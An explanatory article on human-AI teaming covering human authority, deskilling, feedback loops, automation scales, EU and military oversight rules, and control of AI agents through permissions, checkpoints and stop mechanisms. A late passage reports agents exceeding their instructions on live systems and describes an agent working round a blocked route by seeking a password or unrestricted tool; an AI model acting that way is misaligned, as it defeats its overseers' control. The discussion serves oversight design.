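# Human-AI teaming: keeping people in charge, preserving their skill and preventing harmful feedback loops

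## What a human-AI team is and what the three principles ask

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose combined work produces a decision or result. Hospitals, police forces, public agencies and companies use such teams, and are commonly given three pieces of advice: keep people in authority over the decision, use AI to add to human skill instead of replacing it, and watch for feedback loops that make results worse over time.

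Germany's breast screening programme has teams of this kind. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 462,000 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists, doctors who interpret medical images, read each woman's scans separately. If either sees something suspicious, a group of doctors decides together whether to call her back for tests. The AI software comes from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. It tags the scans that look safest as "normal" in the doctor's worklist. It also has a safety net for when a doctor passes a scan that the software has rated highly suspicious. An alert then marks the suspicious area, and the doctor must accept or reject the alert.

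At least one doctor used the software for 260,739 of the women. Doctors saw 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. They also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged normal. An override is a decision to act against the AI's advice, such as rejecting an alert or sending on a scan tagged normal.

The power to override is part of human authority, which is a person's real power to make, refuse, change or stop a decision, with the information, time and competence to use it. Using it well means appropriate reliance, which is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People often fail at this through automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists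 rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, very experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but its figures can't be used as a rate for ordinary screening because the experimenters planted errors far more often than systems in clinical use make them. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice. Five radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

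Augmentation means using AI to raise what people can do while they keep the skills needed to judge its work. The German results look good on the first half of that definition. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimated detection at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, with no rise in recalls. Doctors chose scan by scan whether to use the software, so the study was not randomised, but a randomised Swedish trial found a similar gain. Neither study establishes complementarity, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, because neither had a group in which the AI worked alone. The second half of the definition concerns deskilling, which is losing a skill through lack of practice, and "never-skilling", which is failing to acquire it at all.

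When a doctor rejects an alert, the woman goes home without further tests unless the second doctor flags her scan, and nobody learns at that point whether the alert was right. Suppose the vendor later uses the programme's records for retraining, which means updating a model on data gathered since its release. If her scan is recorded as healthy, the next version will learn to classify similar scans as healthy. This would be a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs change the people, data or outcomes that shape its later outputs. Predictions can also change the outcome they predict. A self-fulfilling prediction leads to actions that make it come true, as when doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts death. A self-defeating prediction leads to actions that prevent the predicted outcome, as when a warning prompts early treatment.

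To account for such effects, an organisation needs a comparison group of cases it deliberately handles without the AI's influence. The German study had something close to one. The software scored every woman's scans, but doctors who worked in their ordinary viewer never saw the scores, so the AI did not influence the care of 201,079 women. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the doctors decided which women were in this group.

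### Team or tool

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report written mainly with military operations in mind, requires more of a team than combined work. Members must depend on one another in pursuing a common goal, and each must have some autonomy. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but none of these is a teammate. People who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. Autonomy here always means freedom from someone's control to do a particular thing. A person who may act only on an order has very little, while a spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has a lot for that one action.

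The screening software passes this test in a small way. It selects scans for an alert without human approval, and whether the alert appears depends on what the doctor has just decided. But it does much less than a colleague who notices that the doctor is tired and takes over some of the list. The committee said that the AI of 2022 fell well short of being an effective teammate.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, would prefer designers to drop the idea of a human-AI team. Shneiderman (2021) expects future systems to be "supertools" and "active appliances". He objects partly because computers "are not responsible participants, neither legally nor morally", as he writes in *The case against tomorrow's robots looking like people*. He cites a warning from Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan that human-like robots lead people to expect responsibility from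 them. He also argues that engineers who try to build a teammate tend to copy human abilities and waste the machine's own. One group working on a rescue robot had it describe its camera images to the operators in text messages, although showing them the video would have given them more information sooner. His preferred model is the Da Vinci surgical robot, which does only what a surgeon at the console directs.

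The committee granted that these arguments had merit but kept the word. It pointed out that armed forces have long worked with animals, so a teammate need not be human. The word also leaves open who is in control, since a pilot and a navigator are teammates although the pilot commands. By keeping it, the National Academies hoped to draw on three decades of research on how team members share information and cover for one another. The committee also advised against giving AI human-like features, which addresses much of Shneiderman's complaint.

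Both sides want a person in charge, but they disagree about whether people who think of software as a teammate will come to treat it as sharing the blame, whatever the rules say. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal, have made this question more pressing. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents have grown from tools into team members, but concedes that AI cannot be entirely responsible for decisions. The bank BNY calls its agents "digital employees", and its chief information officer told Fortune (2026) that "accountability always remains with our people". That policy is sensible, but it leaves open whether someone who works beside a "digital employee" checks its output as closely as they would check a spreadsheet.

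### Where the principles come from

The link between responsibility and control predates modern AI and comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, especially in aviation. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) of NASA set out a concept and guidelines for automating aircraft. *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) quotes his starting point: "Humans are responsible for outcomes in human-machine systems". It follows that humans must be in command of those systems. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM* how Billings applied this to air traffic control. In his account, a controller who will take the blame must have full authority, because nobody can fairly answer for something they do not control.

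This argument is about fairness and does not show that a person in command gets better results. An organisation could also remove the unfairness by taking responsibility off the operator instead of giving the operator authority. For example, a manufacturer might accept liability for a function that no operator can override. Billings took human responsibility as fixed, as does Shneiderman, who expects every legal system to keep treating it that way.

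The concern about skill is just as old. Wiener and Curry, in *Flight-deck automation* (1980), already listed loss of proficiency among the costs of cockpit automation, along with crews' failure to heed automatic alarms. The habit of checking results also owes much to aviation, which uses flight recorders and reports of near misses. Shneiderman wants every robot to have the equivalent of a flight recorder. The early writers mostly had machines with fixed rules in mind, but a model that learns from data can go wrong even when its code stays the same. Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, predicted flu outbreaks from people's Google searches. After people began to search differently and Google revised its search algorithms, the predictions failed badly enough that the company closed the project.

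### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argues that designers see human operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, rather than tasks chosen to suit a person. These tasks are watching the system and taking over when it fails.

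Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, but after a long spell of watching may overshoot the target and correct repeatedly, as an inexperienced operator would. Operators are also called to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge, like manual skill, fades without regular use. People build a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need to know the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

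Watching is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is out of hand. The more basic problem is that operators are asked to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

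The first automated plants worked partly because the people watching them had once operated plants manually. The operators who succeeded them would not have that experience, a problem that decades later came to be called never-skilling. The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though they cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. She also recommended that systems fail obviously. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

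Bainbridge was reasoning from other people's studies, and later evidence has corrected part of her account. Werfelman (2015) reports a NASA-led simulator study of 16 airline pilots. Their manual control held up well even when they said they seldom practised, but some mental skills had faded, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This weakens her point about manual skill and supports her point about knowledge. The German screening software avoids some of this problem because the doctor reads every scan and gives a verdict before any alert appears. A clinic that let the software clear the "normal" scans by itself would save a great deal of time, but it would move its doctors closer to the position of Bainbridge's operators.

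### What would break each principle

Almost any arrangement that includes a person satisfies advice such as "keep a human in the loop". The principles are more useful if they are specific enough that an organisation can fail to meet them.

The authority principle is that whoever answers for a decision must be able to refuse, change or stop it in practice, whatever the level of automation and whatever the law demands. The National Academies cite a NATO working group's conditions for meaningful control: the person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Boeing's 737 MAX did not meet these conditions. Software meant to prevent stalls kept pushing the nose down, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. According to Killoran and Park, in *Human-Centered AI,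 by Ben Shneiderman*, the developers thought the software so reliable that they had not told pilots it was there. The crew in the first crash were formally in command, but they could not predict what the software would do because they did not know it existed.

Augmentation requires that people do better with the AI than they did before it, and that they can still do enough of the work unaided to tell when the AI is wrong. An organisation that measures only assisted results cannot know whether it meets the second condition. Four Polish endoscopy centres may have unintentionally failed to meet it. Sánchez reports that after the centres began using AI routinely, their doctors found precancerous growths less often in examinations without it.

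Under the feedback rule, someone must regularly compare the system's outputs with what happened, in all cases and not only those it flagged, and must have the power to change or withdraw the system. Hundreds of US hospitals broke this rule by using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors using the model could not see this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

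The three principles depend on one another. A doctor who has full power to reject an alert but lacks the skill to read the scan can only guess or defer. Doctors build that skill by finding out how their judgements turned out, so the German doctors who rejected 1,156 alerts would need to know which of those women had cancer to get better at deciding which alerts to reject. Their managers would need the same information to tell whether the doctors' power to reject alerts was sparing women needless tests or depriving some of them of an early diagnosis.

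## How decision authority is divided between people and AI

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to find claims that may be fraudulent. The office could give the AI any of five roles:

- Inform: the AI shows an officer that a claimant's declared earnings do not match the tax records.
- Recommend: it advises the officer to suspend the payments.
- Act after approval: it prepares the suspension and sends it once the officer agrees.
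- Act unless vetoed: it announces that it will suspend the payments on Friday, and does so if the officer has not objected by then.
- Act under supervision: it suspends the payments at once, while the officer watches its work and can reverse a suspension or switch the system off.

The biggest difference between these roles is what happens when the officer does nothing. If the AI informs, recommends or waits for approval, the claimant keeps receiving money. If it acts under supervision, or acts unless the officer vetoes it, the payments stop. An officer with 200 cases and one afternoon will leave many of them untouched, so the default will determine whether those claimants keep getting paid.

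It is sometimes safer for a system to act without waiting for a person. The National Academies describe a US Air Force system that takes control of a fighter aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. A pilot who has blacked out can't approve a recovery manoeuvre, so a system that waited for approval would fail in that case. The right default depends on whether acting wrongly or waiting too long would do more harm, and whether anyone can undo that harm. For example, a benefits office can repay a benefit it wrongly suspended, but by then the claimant may have missed a rent payment.

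### Scales of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT drew up the best-known scale of automation in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens simplified its ten levels in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The table paraphrases their version and adds what each level leaves to the person.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
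|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and act alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow or ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Respond afterwards |
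| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Ask, then respond |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Respond if told |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes from acting only with a person's approval to acting unless the person vetoes it. From level 7 upwards the computer always acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. This still affects authority, because people can't reverse a decision they don't know about.

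Most tasks have several parts, so giving a whole system a single level can be misleading. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. The German breast screening software, for example, scores every scan automatically, so its level for analysis is high. Its alerts only suggest a decision, which is level 4, and it doesn't carry out any decisions. If a clinic let the software clear "normal" scans without a doctor, its level for analysis would stay the same, but its level for decisions on those scans would rise to 7 or above.

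Which function a designer automates matters a great deal. The National Academies concluded from decades of experiments that AI is most useful, and least likely to leave people unaware of what is happening, when it helps them understand a situation. When AI performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting, people are least aware of what is happening and least able to cope with its errors. More automation improves results while all goes well but can make them worse when something fails, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect. Intermediate levels of automation keep people somewhat better informed than full automation does, but usually not by enough to solve the problem, so an organisation can't make a system safe just by choosing an intermediate level.

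Critics object that these scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and assume a fixed division of work. Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who have both studied automation levels experimentally, reply that levels can change during a task and that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. The scales seem good for stating who may do what, but they are much weaker for predicting how well the person will perform, which also depends on workload, training and the display.

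When the level of automation can change, either the system sets it ("adaptive" automation) or the operator does ("adaptable" automation). The few studies that compare the two have generally found better performance and lower workload when the operator chooses. But an operator may be too busy to change the level just when more help would be useful. Setting the level is also a form of authority, because it determines who makes the decisions that follow.

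### Where authority passes in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has used these ideas to classify AI based on machine learning. Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper, published in March 2024, defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The paper sets out six levels but gives detailed guidance only for Levels 1 and 2.

| EASA level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
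|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Helps the user choose a decision | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Makes and carries out decisions, with a person who can step in | Limited, after an alert |
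| 3B: non-supervised automation | Makes and carries out decisions with no user involved | None |

In EASA's examples, a Level 1B assistant suggests a radio frequency and the pilot accepts or changes it. A Level 2A system might decide to continue an automatic landing, but the pilot can still abandon the approach. Level 2B would include a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. It would share goals with the human pilot, discuss plans in ordinary language and help reassign tasks during the flight. At Level 3A, one operator oversees a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight when an alert makes it necessary.

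Authority passes to the system in two steps. Between Levels 2A and 2B, the pilot goes from being able to cross-check every decision to letting the system make some of them fairly independently, but can still intervene in every action. At Level 3A, the person can override only selected decisions, when safety requires it and after an alert. This second step is larger because the person no longer chooses when to check the system. If the system fails to recognise that it is in trouble, no alert sounds and the person won't know to override it. EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, but expects the transfer of authority at Level 3 to require new thinking about who is accountable for the result.

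Level 2A, where EASA describes the pilot's authority as "full", includes two kinds of system. Some carry out decisions the pilot has already made. Others, such as the automatic landing, go ahead unless the pilot intervenes, so a distracted pilot has in effect agreed to land. This is an important change from Level 1B in what happens when the person does nothing, although EASA's table records no loss of authority between the two levels.

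A system gets the highest level it can reach in any of its functions, and keeps that level even when it is doing something simpler. If in doubt, the applicant must assume the higher level. The amount of evidence a manufacturer must provide depends in part on this level and on how dangerous a failure would be. A pilot cannot use the level to tell who is in charge at a given moment. A low level also does not mean that AI can be used in every part of the aircraft, since EASA said it would at first keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions.

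The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the scheme gives AI too much authority. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that could be read as giving AI "operational authority, even limited" in safety-critical work, and it wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. Taken literally, this would rule out Level 2B and everything above it, and probably the automatic landing decision at 2A. The fighter aircraft's ground-avoidance system is a good argument against so broad a rule, because giving that system brief authority saves lives. The association has a stronger case against "black box" systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, because a pilot has little chance of predicting when one will need correcting.

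EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, draft specifications that EASA presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. The draft covers Level 1 (assistance) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming). Under it, certified systems could not keep learning while in operation. Developers would have to train updates separately and introduce them through a controlled process. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

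Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper followed on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or not present (EASA, 2026). An unofficial blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two substitutes for a person in the cockpit: remote oversight, in which someone steps in after an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which an independent technical system does the monitoring. If the final version keeps delegated oversight, EASA will have to explain how it satisfies a law that refers to oversight by "natural persons". Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed the document as a proposal.

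In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also set out a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or feeding into a decision. It suggested that regulators ask whether the role a manufacturer expects of the person is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. This question is a better test than the level alone, because two systems at Level 2A can give the pilot very different amounts of time to react.

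### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Under Article 14, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

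- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to use these abilities on each decision. A benefits system that suspended payments by itself could comply if officers could understand it, reverse its decisions and stop it. Other laws might still forbid such a system. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, restricts significant decisions about people made without human involvement.

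Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

The Act divides oversight between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. The provider builds in safeguards or specifies steps for the organisation to take. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* highlights two further safeguards: constraints that the system itself cannot override, and features that help overseers decide when to step in. Both apply only "where appropriate",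 so lawmakers probably did not mean to require them of every provider. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets how many cases one person may oversee or how long each should take. An office could therefore buy a well-designed system, train its officers properly and still give them too little time. Experiments would have to test whether people use these powers well when they do have time.

Article 14 does not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. For aviation, the Act instead leaves EASA and the European Commission to work its requirements into aviation law.

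### Military rules

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and military rules describe human authority more loosely. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it.

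The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise judgment earlier, by deciding to use a weapon against a certain kind of target in a certain area for a limited time. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. This flexibility is practical because a crew defending a ship against incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond. But the word "appropriate" makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether a particular weapon complies. Article 14's "appropriate and proportionate" is also vague, but an inspector can at least check whether a system has a stop button.

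No international treaty settles the matter. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draw up a text. Governments left open whether the text will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted making it so.

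### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats in the debate over autonomous weapons often ask for "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" excludes cases in which a person is formally involved but contributes nothing. For example, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but the weapon would do much the same if the button press were automated.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define "meaningful human control". They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people control an action when it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to systems made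 up of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to hit a military vehicle but would hold fire if an ambulance pulled up beside it. If an ambulance does pull up and the weapon fires anyway, it fails to track the commander's reasons, even if the commander personally launched it. Holding fire would meet the condition better, even if nobody was watching at that moment.

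The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and its likely effects, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible. This person could be an engineer or a senior commander instead of the operator. Naming a manager as accountable after the event doesn't meet the condition if that manager never understood the system.

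This account explains why a person's presence may add nothing, and it allows people far from the individual decision to have control, whereas Billings wanted authority to rest with the person operating the aircraft. The account has two weaknesses as a practical standard. Designers, commanders and the public may have different reasons, and the theory does not settle whose should prevail. Tracking is also hard to verify, because testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet. In principle, a system could satisfy both conditions even if nobody could stop it once it had started. Anyone who doubts that testing has covered every case will also want the power to stop the system.

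### Authority over goals and limits

People can have authority over an AI's goals and limits, or over each decision. A commander who chooses the area and the type of target, then leaves each shot to the weapon, has authority over goals and limits. So does a benefits manager who lets the AI suspend payments only above a certain sum and never to families with children. A benefits officer who approves suspensions one by one has authority over each decision.

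The National Academies describe several ways to exercise this broader kind of control. In goal-based control, the person specifies only the result and the system works out how to achieve it. "Playbook" control lies between that and detailed instructions. Operators pick a tested pattern of behaviour, such as a way for several drones to search an area, and can restrict parts of it before the machines carry it out. In studies, mostly with unmanned vehicles, playbooks reduced operators' workload even when conditions were unpredictable or did not suit the available plays. The committee warned that this kind of control might also leave people less aware of the situation, and so less likely to notice that they need to step in.

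A manager who sets limits in advance can consult lawyers, look at past cases and take a week over a rule, while an officer may have two minutes for each claim. A good rule also treats similar people alike. However, the manager has to foresee the cases that matter. An officer can notice that a claimant's "undeclared earnings" are really compensation for an injury, but a limit based on the size of the payment does not account for this, and the same mistake will recur in every similar case until someone changes the rule.

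When an office replaces case-by-case approval with limits, power also moves from officers to managers and software suppliers. The office can still truthfully say that "humans remain in control", even though the officer who meets the claimant can no longer change the result.

### AI agents

Approving every decision an AI agent makes soon becomes impractical. An agent fixing a program may search files, edit code and run tests hundreds of times. If it took 300 steps and the user spent 20 seconds approving each, the approvals would take 100 minutes. Most of the steps would be harmless, and the user would have little reason to read the 200th request as carefully as the first. Users therefore need to control agents mainly through limits on what the agents can do, and approve only a small number of steps individually.

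One way to limit an agent is to restrict its permissions. The user or employer decides which files the agent can read, which it can change, which websites it can visit and how much it can spend. If the agent's account can't delete customer records, protecting them doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction, provided it can't get access to another account. But permissions don't control how well the agent uses the access it has, so an agent that needs to send email for one task can usually send an ill-judged email too.

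Checkpoints can stop some of the harmful actions that permissions allow. The agent acts under supervision, without asking first, while its actions are easy to undo. It waits for approval before a step that is hard to undo, such as paying an invoice, deleting a database or publishing a document. Recognising which steps are irreversible is difficult. Deleting a file is harmless if a backup exists, while reading a confidential file can do lasting damage if the agent later copies its contents into a message. A series of small steps may also add up to something the user would have refused as a whole, so a useful checkpoint shows the combined result as well as the next command.

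The right to stop a task covers problems that nobody foresaw when setting the permissions and checkpoints. People must be able to stop an agent partway through, because it may do damage before it finishes. But an abrupt stop can also cause problems, for example if the agent has moved half of a company's records to a new system. Article 14's idea of a halt "in a safe state" is useful here. The agent, or the software around it, should be able to finish or reverse the current step and record what it has done.

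*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives 14 principles from 106 studies of how people interact with agents. They range from setting accurate expectations at the start to preventing unhealthy dependence and recovering from errors. Under the principle on shared control, people should always be able to intervene in what an agent does, and control should shift with the phase and risk of the task. Zhu, Wang and colleagues propose testing this by asking whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect the agent's work. A product with a stop button could still fail on inspection if users can't see enough of the work to know when to press it.

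Another principle advises designers to minimize non-urgent interruptions because people tolerate them poorly. This conflicts with shared control, since every request for approval is an interruption. Checkpoints are a reasonable compromise if designers save them for steps with serious consequences. The review also cites a collaborative game experiment in which an agent's failures to act damaged trust less than its wrong actions did. This gives some support for designing agents to pause when they are unsure, though a pause in a game does far less harm than one during a cyberattack.

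To try out the principles, three evaluators rated nine products on a scale from −2 to +2. ChatGPT averaged +1.14, the coding agent Claude Code +0.43 and the companion app Character.ai −0.36. Products scored higher on principles about behaviour during an interaction, including shared control, than on those about longer relationships. The scores are the researchers' own judgements after about an hour and a half with each product, and the averages mix control with matters such as tone and memory. They are a reasonable first check on design, but can't show whether a user could stop the AI in the middle of a long task.

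Zhu and colleagues concede that many of the underlying studies involved older, scripted agents, but argue that the principles do not depend on the technology because they reflect the relationship between person and agent. This is convincing for the need to interrupt an agent, which surely grows as agents do more. It is less convincing for how users and agents should share control, since people could follow an agent that took a few steps far more easily than they can follow one that takes hundreds.

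Permissions, checkpoints and stops all restrict an agent from outside. Microsoft is also trying to shape how its models respond to such restrictions. In September, it released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The 37-page document will guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

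Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task they can't finish within the rules rather than look for a way round them. This last requirement addresses a weakness of permissions, because an agent that prioritizes finishing its work may respond to a blocked route by searching for a password or a second tool that its user forgot to restrict.

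In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents had gone beyond their instructions, some on other organisations' live systems. Microsoft had not yet used its draft code in training when it published it, so nobody knows how reliably a model trained on it would give up when it should. Until there is good evidence that models give up when they should, the permissions and the stop mechanism have to work even when the agent does not cooperate.

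## When a person's final say improves the result

Anyone who can override an AI will sometimes correct its mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a benefit claim is fraudulent, three numbers determine which effect is larger:

- *a* is the share of cases in which the AI's advice is right.
- *r1* is the share of right advice that the person accepts.
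- *r2* is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects.

The team gets a case right when the person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, so:

team accuracy = a·r1 + (1 − a)·r2

The AI alone would score *a*. The person therefore adds accuracy only if:

r2 / (1 − r1) > a / (1 − a)

To improve the result, a person must be more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice, by a factor greater than the odds that the AI is right. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, so the odds are 9 to 1, and a benefits officer rejects 5% of its right advice. The officer must then reject more than 45% of its wrong advice to improve the result. An officer who rejects only 30% of it will, in 1,000 cases, correct 30 of the AI's 100 errors but overturn 45 of its 900 right answers. The team will be right in 88.5% of cases, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

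The test gets harder to pass as the AI improves. In the table, only the AI changes from row to row, while the officer always accepts 95% of right advice and rejects 30% of wrong advice.

| AI alone | Share of wrong advice the officer must reject to break even | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 82.0% |
| 90% | 45% | 88.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 91.8% |
| 99% | Impossible | 94.4% |

If an AI is right 99% of the time, an officer who catches every error but also overturns 5% of the right answers would lower accuracy to about 95%. An officer who catches 45% of the errors would lower accuracy by overturning more than about one in 220 right answers. The officer may also catch a smaller share of errors than before, since the mistakes that a better AI still makes are likely to be harder to spot.

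Put more simply, the condition is that right overrides must outnumber wrong ones. An office can check this from the overridden cases alone, if it can find out who was right. But passing this test only shows that the officers and the AI together do better than the AI alone. If the AI is bad enough, an office could pass easily and still do worse than its officers did before they had it.

The formula also works for decisions with more than two options, such as a diagnosis, if *r1* is the share of cases in which the person ends up with the right answer after right advice and *r2* is that share after wrong advice. Raising *r2* is harder here, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

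### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results mostly show what happens when a person has the final say. On average, teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a medium to large gain, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

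The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better on their own. Teams beat people working alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where it was better. One of the studies used the same design on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with AI advice, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, a person's final say loses much of its value once the AI is better at the task than they are.

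Teams also did worse at deciding than at creating. They scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above when producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. The researchers attribute the difference to creative work combining insight, which people are good at, with routine filling-in, which AI is good at.

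These experiments are now old, and most involved AI that classified or predicted rather than generated text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023, so one might have expected newer models to do better in teams.

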